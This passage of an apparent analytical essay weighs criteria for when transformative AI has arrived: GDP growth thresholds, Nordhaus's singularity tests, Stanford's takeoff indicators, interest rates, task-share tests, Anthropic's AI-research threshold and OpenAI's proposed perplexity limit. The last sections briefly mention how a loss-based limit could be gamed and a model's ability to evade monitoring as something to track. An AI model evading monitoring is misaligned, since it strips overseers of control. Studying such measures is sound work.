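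Most rich countries no longer use the prices of a single year. In 1996, American statisticians switched to chaining, which compares each period with the next using prices from both and then links the comparisons. In the brass example, the American formula takes the geometric mean of 3 and 1.36, which is about 2.0. Wentworth accepts that chaining corrects some of the distortion but thinks the conclusion still holds over long periods.

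A commenter on the essay made the deeper objection that a good should sometimes lose weight as it gets cheaper. Wine of the 2058 vintage is impossible to produce today at any price and will be cheap in 2058, but nobody would call that a revolution. Chained GDP weights a good by how much people spend on it, not by how far its price falls. If people always spent half their money on brass, brass would keep half the weight in every comparison, however cheap it became. Brass loses weight in Wentworth's example because spending on it falls from a half to a third of the total.

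This is a good defence of chained GDP for changes over a few years, but shifts in spending can still determine whether growth crosses a threshold. Suppose AI doubles the quantity of some goods every year while all others grow by 1%. If the fast-growing goods take 30% of spending, output grows by about 31% and crosses Davidson's threshold. If people then have as much of these goods as they want and spend only 3% of their money on them, output grows by about 4%, although technology is improving just as quickly.

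Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that new goods could cause this. For example, an economy might produce only food, in quantities that grow by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as before and music too. But they gradually move their spending from food to music, so growth in real GDP falls towards 1%. This would happen even if statisticians recorded every price and quantity perfectly, so Erdil and Besiroglu's requirement that the figures include new products helps with measurement errors but not with Trammell's problem.

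Trammell still takes the case for explosive growth seriously. If robots could make everything, including more robots, output could grow as fast as robots could copy themselves. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so there is no obvious low limit on that rate. But something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, might limit GDP growth. Trammell puts the chance of this at about one in three. Overall, Trammell gives even odds that GDP growth will never exceed about ten times its current rate, which is roughly the 30% threshold. By this estimate, even AI that transformed the world could well fail to push growth that high.

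The objection mainly weakens what people can infer from slow growth. If measured world output grew by 30% a year for several years, something extraordinary would almost certainly have happened. If it grew by 4%, AI might have changed little, or it might have changed a lot while people moved their spending to new and scarcer things.

### Recoveries, booms and the length of the period

The 30% rule compares output with its previous peak, so recovery from a collapse doesn't count as growth. The other proposals don't make this comparison. If a war or pandemic halved world output and people rebuilt it within four years, Christiano's test would count the recovery as the slower of its two doublings, even though output had only returned to its earlier level. Requiring the doubling to start from the highest earlier level would fix this.

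Recovery from a disaster can also trigger productivity thresholds. After a war, repairing a few bridges and power stations can put many idle factories back to work, so output rises much faster than labour and capital. In the long-run series, world growth first reached 0.3% in 1400, half a century after the Black Death, and some of that growth was probably recovery. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay discounts the growth after 1350 for this reason.

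Catch-up growth can also cause false alarms when a threshold uses one country's figures. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year for long stretches of the twentieth century, largely by building up capital and adopting existing technology from elsewhere. Under a national threshold of 10%, each of these periods would have counted as a new technological transition. A threshold based on world output is less prone to this error because few countries catch up at once, and one restricted to the richest economies would exclude most catch-up growth.

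Booms are harder to exclude, because they can take output well above its old peak. A threshold could require fast growth to last, but most proposals don't specify how long. By Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, a single year is enough. One of their arguments for explosive growth is that companies might automate many tasks within a short time, causing a large but possibly temporary surge. One year of 30% growth, followed by a return to 3%, would fit about nine years of ordinary growth into one, but the growth rate would be no higher afterward than before.

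Trammell instead counts a peak growth rate only if it lasts until output has grown about tenfold, which takes nearly nine years at 30% growth and 78 years at 3%. A minimum based on total growth suits transitions of unknown speed better than a fixed number of years, because the wait gets shorter as growth gets faster. Christiano's doublings have the same advantage and a shorter wait.

Any such minimum delays the announcement of a transition. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay imagines American output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7. The commenter suggests that an observer would begin to think growth had entered a new phase only at the end of the second doubling, 22 years after the start. Annual growth would have averaged about 5% and then 10%, without crossing any of the output thresholds in the table, and the point of no return might already have passed.

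### Growth in 2026

Current growth is far below all of these thresholds. The world economy would have to grow about ten times as fast as its average since 1900 to reach Davidson's. American output per hour rose by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the CSIS analysis discussed earlier. Brynjolfsson estimates that it rose by 2.7% in 2025, double the average of the previous decade, according to *Erik Brynjolfsson* in Barron's. The three-to-five-times rule applies to TFP, which barely rose in the year to early 2026 by CSIS's preferred measure. If the rule applied to output per hour instead, growth would still need to reach 4–7%.

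*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a bet with a much lower threshold. Brynjolfsson has bet the economist Robert Gordon that American productivity, measured as output per hour in private business outside farming, will grow by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The bet is a model of an operational criterion, and the ten-year average should cancel out much of the distortion from firms keeping and then shedding surplus workers. But a win would not show that AI had transformed the economy, because computers would have passed the same test. American productivity grew by more than 2.8% a year in the decade ending in 2005.

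Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes a case of "extreme change" in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030, far beyond mainstream estimates of AI's effects. If that rise took four years, growth would average about 7% a year. That rate could meet the TFP definition, depending on how much of the growth came from extra capital, but it would be well short of Christiano's four-year doubling and less than a quarter of the rate Davidson calls explosive.

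## Statistical indicators that watch for an acceleration

An economy heading for growth of 20 or 30% a year should look different before it gets there. For example, firms would spend more on machines and less on wages, and computers and software would make up more of their capital. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used this idea to design six tests for an "economic singularity", a boundary after which progress in computing and AI makes growth rise rapidly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since built twelve indicators based on the same idea.

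### The model behind Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus's 2017 draft, which has the same six tests, sets out the model. Firms produce everything with labour and "information capital", meaning computers, software and similar equipment that improves quickly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital as capital gets cheaper. If *σ* is 1.25, a 1% fall in the relative cost of capital leads firms to use about 1.25% more of it per worker, so capital takes a larger share of their spending. If *σ* is below 1, the same fall leads them to use less than 1% more, and capital's share falls.

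In a standard version of such a model, capital's share of income, *α*, follows

*α* / (1 − *α*) = constant × (effective capital per worker)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)

Effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its quality. Suppose capital receives 40% of income and effective capital per worker doubles. If *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is 1.25, capital's share rises to about 43%. If *σ* is 0.8, the share falls to about 36%, and further improvements in computers matter less and less.

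Growth is then

*g* = *α* × (growth of effective capital) + (1 − *α*) × (growth of labour)

When *σ* is above 1, *α* rises towards 100%, and growth depends more and more on capital. Since firms also use capital to produce more capital, growth keeps accelerating. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, capital that improves by 10% a year and *σ* of 1.25. Growth was unremarkable for decades, then rose beyond the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also grew explosively, although workers' share of income shrank towards zero.

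Each test looks for a condition or a consequence of this process. The results are those of the 2017 draft.

| Test | Why it matters in the model | Result for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Growth can't accelerate without it | Ambiguous, with estimates close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | This is the acceleration itself | Negative. Growth peaked in the 1950s |
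| Rising capital share of income | Firms replace labour with capital | Positive, up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Information capital accumulates rapidly | Negative. The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | The fastest-improving equipment displaces the rest | Positive, but slow |
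| Productivity growth missing from official figures | Poor measurement could hide an acceleration | Negative. Industries that use computers showed no broad surge |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He defined it as growth above 20% a year, which his simulation reached when capital's share of income hit 80%. At the recent rate of increase, capital's share of American income would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock.

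These dates are much weaker evidence than the test results, because a straight line is a poor way to forecast a process that is supposed to accelerate. Nordhaus called the exercise "primitive". The test results are harder to dismiss as measurement errors. Nordhaus pointed out in his 2015 draft that both positive tests compare sums of money, so they don't depend on how well statisticians adjust for better products. He also estimated that counting the value of people's unpaid time on the internet would have added only about 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth since 1995.

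A larger limitation is that the tests cover only one route to a singularity. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. AI could also raise growth by speeding up research, which is closer to the idea behind Roodman's curve. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the work, one commenter objected that Nordhaus had used a small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions, but still counted the results as evidence against a singularity soon.

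### What the Stanford lab kept and added

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Takeoff Tracker* keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. The lab dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also dropped productivity growth that the official accounts miss, because nobody regularly publishes estimates of it, but hopes to add a measure later.

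The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move in either direction during a takeoff, which makes it little use for detecting one. Firms might build a great deal of capital before automation raised output much, so the ratio would rise at first. Later, each machine might produce ever more, and the ratio would fall.

The lab added growth in output and labour productivity, the real interest rate, and growth in energy consumption and electricity generation. It included the energy measures because rapid automation would probably need a lot of power. It also added a "network-adjusted" capital share, which traces spending on a product back through its supply chain. Suppose a manufacturer sells a device for $100, of which $30 goes to its workers, $20 to the owners of its capital and $50 to a parts supplier. If the supplier's $50 ends up divided equally between workers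 and owners of capital, capital receives another $25, and its total share is 45%. At 100%, machines would be making machines without any paid human work. The lab follows this share for electronics and for whichever industry has the highest share.

### How the lab grades an indicator

The grade depends on how unusual an indicator's recent values are compared with its own past. The lab works through five steps:

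1. It arranges each indicator so that an increase points towards takeoff. A share can't exceed 100%, so the lab converts it to ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), which has no upper limit.
2. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model allows for the fact that a year above the trend often follows another.
3. It uses the fitted model to simulate an artificial history, then fits the same kind of model to that history. Repeating this many times shows how far the estimated trend could be wrong.
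4. From each of these refitted models, it simulates values for the years after 2019. It does not extend the trend to the present, but centres the simulated values on the trend's level in 2010.
5. It compares a one-year average of the real data with the same average in the simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile is "strong" evidence, and one from the 80th up to the 95th is "mild". A value at or below the 20th percentile is "contradictory", and anything else is "neutral".

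The lab launched its AI indicators in June 2026. That month's reading was as follows.

| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research and development (R&D) as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy consumption; the real interest rate; the network-adjusted capital share in electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
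| Contradictory | None |

The lab found no decisive evidence of takeoff. All three direct measures of faster growth were neutral, and most of the higher grades came from changes in what firms own. The capital share in electronics, which should rise if machines are replacing workers in making machines, was flat or slightly falling.

### Chance and old trends

With twelve indicators, some will look unusual by luck. If they were independent and nothing had changed, the chance that at least one would reach the 95th percentile is

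1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The chance of at least two strong grades is about 12%. On average, 2.4 of the twelve indicators would reach the 80th percentile by chance, whereas five did in June. The chance of five or more would be about 7% if the indicators were independent, but they are not. Software appears in two of them, and growth in output and in labour productivity usually rise together. Related indicators tend to give false alarms at the same time, so five high grades are less surprising than the calculation implies. The lab's monthly updates also create more opportunities for false alarms. Even if each year were a single independent draw, at least one strong grade would appear by chance within five years about 95% of the time.

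However, the two strong grades probably owe more to the method than to luck. The lab notes that both indicators are continuing a long upward trend, and the fourth step of the method favours such trends. An indicator that had risen by 0.3 points a year since 1997, and usually stayed within a point or so of its trend, would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level by 2026. That is far beyond the bar for strong evidence, even though the trend would not have changed since the 1990s. If the lab had instead compared the 2026 value with the trend extended to that year, the same value would be neutral.

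The lab chose this deliberately so that a trend that persists, or an indicator that keeps its gains from 2010 to 2019, counts as evidence. An indicator that had been falling must recover to a higher level before it counts. For example, real interest rates fell for years before 2020 and then rose by about a percentage point. Today's rates would probably look extraordinary compared with a continued decline, but they are neutral compared with 2010.

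This is a reasonable way to look for a takeoff that builds slowly out of older automation, because in Nordhaus's model capital's share rises for decades before growth becomes remarkable. But for the same reason, a strong grade can't show that AI has changed anything. Nordhaus's two positive tests were also capital's share of income and the share of information capital, and the data for them ended by 2015. He warned that housing and measurement problems might explain much of the rise in capital's share. The mild grade for information-processing equipment has a similar weakness, because its share has only recovered to the level of the early 2000s, and no takeoff followed that earlier peak.

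### Interest rates as an early signal

Interest rates could move before AI had changed production, because they depend partly on what people expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that expecting transformative AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer more interest to attract their money. People who expect AI to cause human extinction also have little reason to save. An indicator that responds to both expectations would partly answer Kokotajlo's objection that output may not accelerate until after the point of no return, although a high rate wouldn't show which outcome investors expected.

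The simplest version is the Ramsey rule,

*r* = *ρ* + *g* / *σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience (which includes the risk of dying), *g* is growth in consumption, and *σ* now measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The exact figure is uncertain because economists usually put *σ* between 0.2 and 2. With *σ* at 2, growth of 30% would give a real rate of 16%, still far above normal.

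Expectations of fast growth should raise interest rates on loans long enough to reach the period of fast growth. If investors were certain that growth would stay at 1% for twenty years and then jump to 30%, a ten-year rate would remain at 2%, while a thirty-year rate would average almost 12%. In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. The Tracker includes only the ten-year rate, so it could miss a takeoff that investors expected in the 2040s.

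To test whether growth and interest rates are linked, Chow and colleagues used government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which give a fairly direct measure of real rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher long-term real rates tended to precede faster growth. Forecasters' expectations across a larger group of countries showed a similar link. However, the periods overlap heavily. The evidence also comes from ordinary variations in growth, so it can't show what bond markets would do if investors expected growth of 30%.

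### Why the bond market is hard to read

Chow and colleagues accept that the rule has exceptions. If AI made the future more uncertain as well as richer on average, people might save more as a precaution, which would push rates down. Rates might not respond if people cared only about how their consumption compared with other people's, or if new products kept extra money as valuable as before. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related objection that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

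Unequal ownership of assets could instead push interest rates down. A 2026 paper by Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models an economy in which households hold different assets. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. This could happen because the gains go to people who own risky assets, while those who rely on safe bonds expect to be worse off and so are keen to save. But rates rise in the model in Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), because owning capital gives households a claim on future AI labour that bonds don't, and lenders demand extra interest for giving up that claim.

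In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, with an average drop of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The falls came mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

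This suggests that investors take AI seriously, but it doesn't show what they expect from it. In a standard model, a fall in yields could mean investors expect slower growth or think extinction is less likely. It could also mean they expect faster growth with unequal gains, as in Maresca's 2026 model, or think AI will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which of these explanations is right.

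The recent rise in real rates gives little support to the idea that markets expect a takeoff. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, examined the natural rate, which is the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Most estimates for the United States have risen by about a percentage point since 2020, but in three-day windows around AI releases, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise, and most of it remains unexplained. Three-day windows would miss investors who changed their minds about AI gradually, so the result doesn't rule out an AI effect. Real rates are also a noisy indicator because they respond to other shocks. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* charts jumps in real yields after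 American tariff announcements and the start of the US–Iran war.

Experts disagree about whether an acceleration would raise or lower interest rates. Nordhaus's 2017 draft predicted that real rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, whereas the Stanford lab counts a rise as evidence of takeoff. Christensen and Rudebusch describe the same split at the US Federal Reserve, where Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate, while Chair Kevin Warsh has argued that AI's effect on costs leaves room for lower rates. The lab dropped the capital-output ratio because its direction was ambiguous, and the case for dropping the interest rate is nearly as strong.

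### A degree of evidence without a date

A set of indicators can pick up changes that a single growth threshold would miss. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) fitted a simple model to US growth since late 2020 and calculated the range that should contain growth in 99% of future quarters. A single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would fall well outside that range, but a quarter at 5% would not. The economy could therefore accelerate considerably before growth alone gave a clear signal. Growth of 5% would be much stronger evidence of an acceleration if capital's share, electricity use and productivity were also rising unusually fast.

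The pattern across the indicators can also help separate explanations. After a recession, output may grow quickly while the share of capital in electronics stays the same. A boom in building data centres would raise electricity use and the share of information equipment, but not necessarily productivity. A revision to one series also matters less with twelve indicators than it would if the rule relied on that series alone.

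However, the lab grades each indicator separately and gives no rule for combining the grades, so two people could agree on all twelve grades and still disagree about whether a takeoff had begun. The grades also measure how unusual a value is, not how large. If annual growth averaged 2.5% and usually varied by about 1.5 points either way, strong evidence would start at around 5%, and growth of 30% would receive the same grade.

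Someone could turn the set of indicators into a criterion by requiring, say, eight strong grades for two years, including those for output and productivity growth. The date of the transition would then depend on how many strong grades are required, how long they must last and the use of 2010 as the starting point. Testing the criterion on past transitions could help settle these choices, but most of the series start in 1997, long after steam and electricity and partway through the spread of computers.

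## Thresholds based on the work AI systems can do

Most of the Stanford indicators can change only after firms start using AI. Developers can test a model's abilities before anyone buys it, so some authors base the threshold on those abilities, or on the share of work that AI could automate. Such a threshold should give earlier warning than a growth rate, and revisions to the national accounts can't change it. But someone still has to decide what counts as work, how much weight to give each kind, and whether AI must be doing the work or only be capable of it.

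### Scientists, jobs and wages

Karnofsky's 2016 post followed its headline definition with a more detailed list, which the Alignment Forum entry reproduces. AI is transformative if it fits any of these descriptions:

- It can do everything human scientists do, without help, in developing another technology that people come to credit as the main driver of a transition as large as the industrial revolution.
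- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016 "and/or" earned more than half of world wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

Only the description about jobs could serve as an operational criterion. The descriptions about science and weapons refer to a transition, so nobody could confirm that AI had met them until the transition had happened and historians had agreed on its cause.

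To apply the criterion about jobs, someone would need a list of the world's jobs in 2016, the tasks in each, what they paid, and what AI would charge to do them. The fixed year is important because automation changes which jobs exist. About three-quarters of American workers farmed in 1800, and fewer than 2% do now. Someone who kept the 1800 list of jobs would find that machines had taken over most of the work. Someone who updated the list every year might never find this, because people kept moving into work that machines couldn't do. (Tractors would still fail Karnofsky's test, since they have needed drivers and he required AI to work unaided.)

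Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) counts only cognitive tasks, not physical ones, and weights them by their economic value in 2020. Davidson measured takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of these tasks and AI that could readily do all of them, and gave roughly even odds that this would take less than three years. AI could "readily" do a task if using it would be profitable and firms would need less than a year to set it up. Davidson's percentages leave out physical work, so they aren't directly comparable with Karnofsky's. If cognitive tasks accounted for 60% of world wages, AI would have to do about 83% of them to account for half of all wages.

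Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an "economic Turing test" in a July 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast. Lenny's Newsletter, which published the interview, presents it as a way of knowing when artificial general intelligence has arrived, probably by 2027–28. Mann's test adapts Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation, applying it to work instead. According to an unofficial summary, *Economic Turing Test*, an AI agent passes for a role if someone contracts it for one to three months and learns only at the end that it was a machine. Transformative AI has arrived when AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Mann suggests testing a representative basket of jobs, like the basket of goods that economists use to compare prices between countries.

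The basket makes the test measurable in principle, but the test would require many trials. Suppose testers try AI in 100 jobs that each represent 1% of total pay, and it passes in 55. The true share could easily be anywhere from 45% to 65%. Estimating it to within five points would take about 400 contracts, and the developer might have replaced the model by the end of a three-month contract. The summary also includes no limit on cost, so an agent that cost ten times a human salary could pass.

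*A Simple Evaluation for Transformative AI* (2025) proposes giving an AI system internet access and a bitcoin address, and asking it to increase the balance within 24 hours by any means. This is a single task, so there is no basket of tasks to choose or weight. Anyone can check the result, but anyone can also pay money into the account, and without a minimum increase, a gain of a few cents would count as success. Another limitation, according to the essay, is that AI would probably already be disrupting the world by the time it could pass.

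### How the weights change the answer

Imagine an economy with 100 hours of work a week, divided among five tasks.

| Task | Hours | Hourly pay | Could AI do it? | Share firms have handed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 10 | $80 | Yes | 30% |
| Preparing accounts | 10 | $40 | Yes | 10% |
| Answering customers | 20 | $20 | Yes | 25% |
| Nursing | 25 | $32 | No | None |
| Cleaning | 35 | $16 | No | None |

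AI could do 60% of tasks, which account for 40% of hours and 54% of wages. It therefore meets a threshold of one half if we measure by tasks or wages, but not by hours. If the threshold requires firms to have automated the work, the economy is far below it, because the work they have automated accounts for only 9% of hours and 13% of wages.

Counting tasks is the least reliable method, since the result depends on how finely somebody divides the work. If a statistician split software into ten separate tasks, AI's share would jump from 60% to 86%. Wages are harder to manipulate, but they change as AI spreads. If competition from AI halved the pay for the three tasks it can do, those tasks would account for only 37% of wages, and AI would drop below the threshold without having lost any ability. Karnofsky and Davidson both avoid this problem by fixing the year used to value the tasks.

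A threshold based on whole jobs is stricter than one based on tasks. If AI could do 95% of all tasks, and each job consisted of twenty tasks picked at random, AI could do every task in only about 36% of jobs.

### AI research as the work to measure

AI companies pay particular attention to whether AI can do AI research, because AI that speeds up this work could bring other abilities sooner. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing risks from its models, has included a threshold for this since before the current version took effect in July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting it. The threshold is met if Anthropic has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress doubles in speed, which the policy defines as making "as much progress in one year" as Anthropic would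 expect in two at its baseline pace.

To apply the doubling rule, Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it saw before AI was helping much. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic may also count a doubling it expects but has not yet observed.

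Another company could be improving its models at the same speed without meeting its own threshold. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its highest threshold for AI self-improvement at either a superhuman research agent or model improvement five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months.

AI has sped up Anthropic's research by so close to a factor of two that the choice of data determines whether the pace counts as doubled. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"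 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models could plausibly have crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.

The review was part of a wider assessment, for which METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have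 raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is less than double, but Anthropic's rule requires only that AI account for a substantial part of the acceleration.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Outsiders also can't check most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even the published data would have been hard to reconstruct from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump in ability followed by the old rate of progress.

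On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner defends the use of expectations because the research behind a faster trend happens before the trend appears in benchmark scores. In an earlier filing, Anthropic had admitted that it noticed past accelerations only after they occurred. But if a company can meet a threshold by forecasting, two people with the same public data no longer have to agree on whether it has been met.

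If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and explains the arithmetic. Progress comes from better methods and larger training runs. Suppose better methods supply 0.6 units of progress and larger runs supply 0.4. For progress to double while the runs still contribute 0.4, methods must contribute 1.6, about 2.7 times as much as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and computing power grows no faster than it used to, labour must increase by a factor of 2.7 squared, or about seven. Cotra's range for this increase is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because improvements get harder to find.

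Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's figure, but such reports are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier staff survey, METR (2026) criticised its small sample and coarse questions, and warned that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Counting code can overstate gains in useful output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–25. In a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, one commenter works out that if half of the original work isn't coding and nothing can substitute for it, even instant coding could at most double useful output. An eightfold increase in code would then mean that much of the extra code added little, or that the engineers had found ways to use code in place of other work.

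A direct test of research skill would avoid both problems. Testers could give an AI system and human experts the same open-ended research questions and compare how much computing power each needed for experiments before reaching an answer. In Cotra's simple model, if the AI system needed half as much as the best expert, the search for better methods would be about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2) without any increase in labour. The test would also cover judgement about what to try next, which a count of code leaves out.

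### A limit based on perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and stop at each limit until they show that they have adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They suggested measuring models by their perplexity, which reflects how well they predict text. OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for comparing models this way eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

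During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a word in a large body of text. If it gives the correct fragment a probability *p*, its loss on that fragment is −ln *p*, and

perplexity = e^(average loss)

A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Lower values of both are better. The losses in the table come from Pachocki's post, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the probabilities are calculated from them using the formula.

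| Point on OpenAI's scale | Average loss | Typical probability given to the correct fragment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Perplexity is a precise scale, but no point on it marks human ability, and people learned what each value meant only by building the models. It also fails a back-test on recent history, because someone watching it would have thought AI was barely improving. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, look much the same on this measure. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training, including the shift to models that reason at length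 before they answer.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He regards the loss as an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards. In Kaplan's figures, which The Rupture Brief reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) adds o3, which scores 149 with roughly the same loss. A limit based on loss could even stop the weaker model first. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

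Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the limit by changing training so that a model's loss gets worse but its abilities don't. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model assigns Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, even though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

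A cap on pretraining could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this may be more dangerous, since flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Companies are also difficult to compare, because each measures its loss on its own private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this with a shared set of test data. They favour the proposal despite its faults, since it would slow progress and companies could amend it later. Kaplan would track the loss alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures cover more than the loss alone, but someone would again have to decide how to combine them.

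### Proofs and paid work

AI has clearly passed some thresholds of ability. The Rupture Brief reports, for example, that OpenAI's models have begun to solve open problems in mathematics. A criterion such as "AI settles a major question that specialists have failed to answer for decades" would be easy to apply, and the date it was met would be known to within weeks.

An employer needs a whole piece of work that somebody can use without redoing it. Researchers could test whether AI can produce such work in software by asking a project's maintainers whether they would accept changes it had written.

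Suppose they would accept half of the changes. If a programmer needs two hours to write a change and twenty minutes to check one, using AI takes twenty minutes plus a 50% chance of another two hours, or 80 minutes on average. That saves a third of the programmer's time, which is valuable, but the programmer is still needed. If checking took an hour instead, AI would save no time at all. A proof in a formal language doesn't have this problem, because a computer can check it with almost no human effort.

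The same gap appears at Anthropic, whose research threshold can be reached by two routes. Anthropic expects AI to double its pace of progress, but says its most capable released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to replacing all its researchers. In the wider economy, most executives have not yet seen AI affect their firms, and world growth remains far below Davidson's threshold.

### Cause or transition

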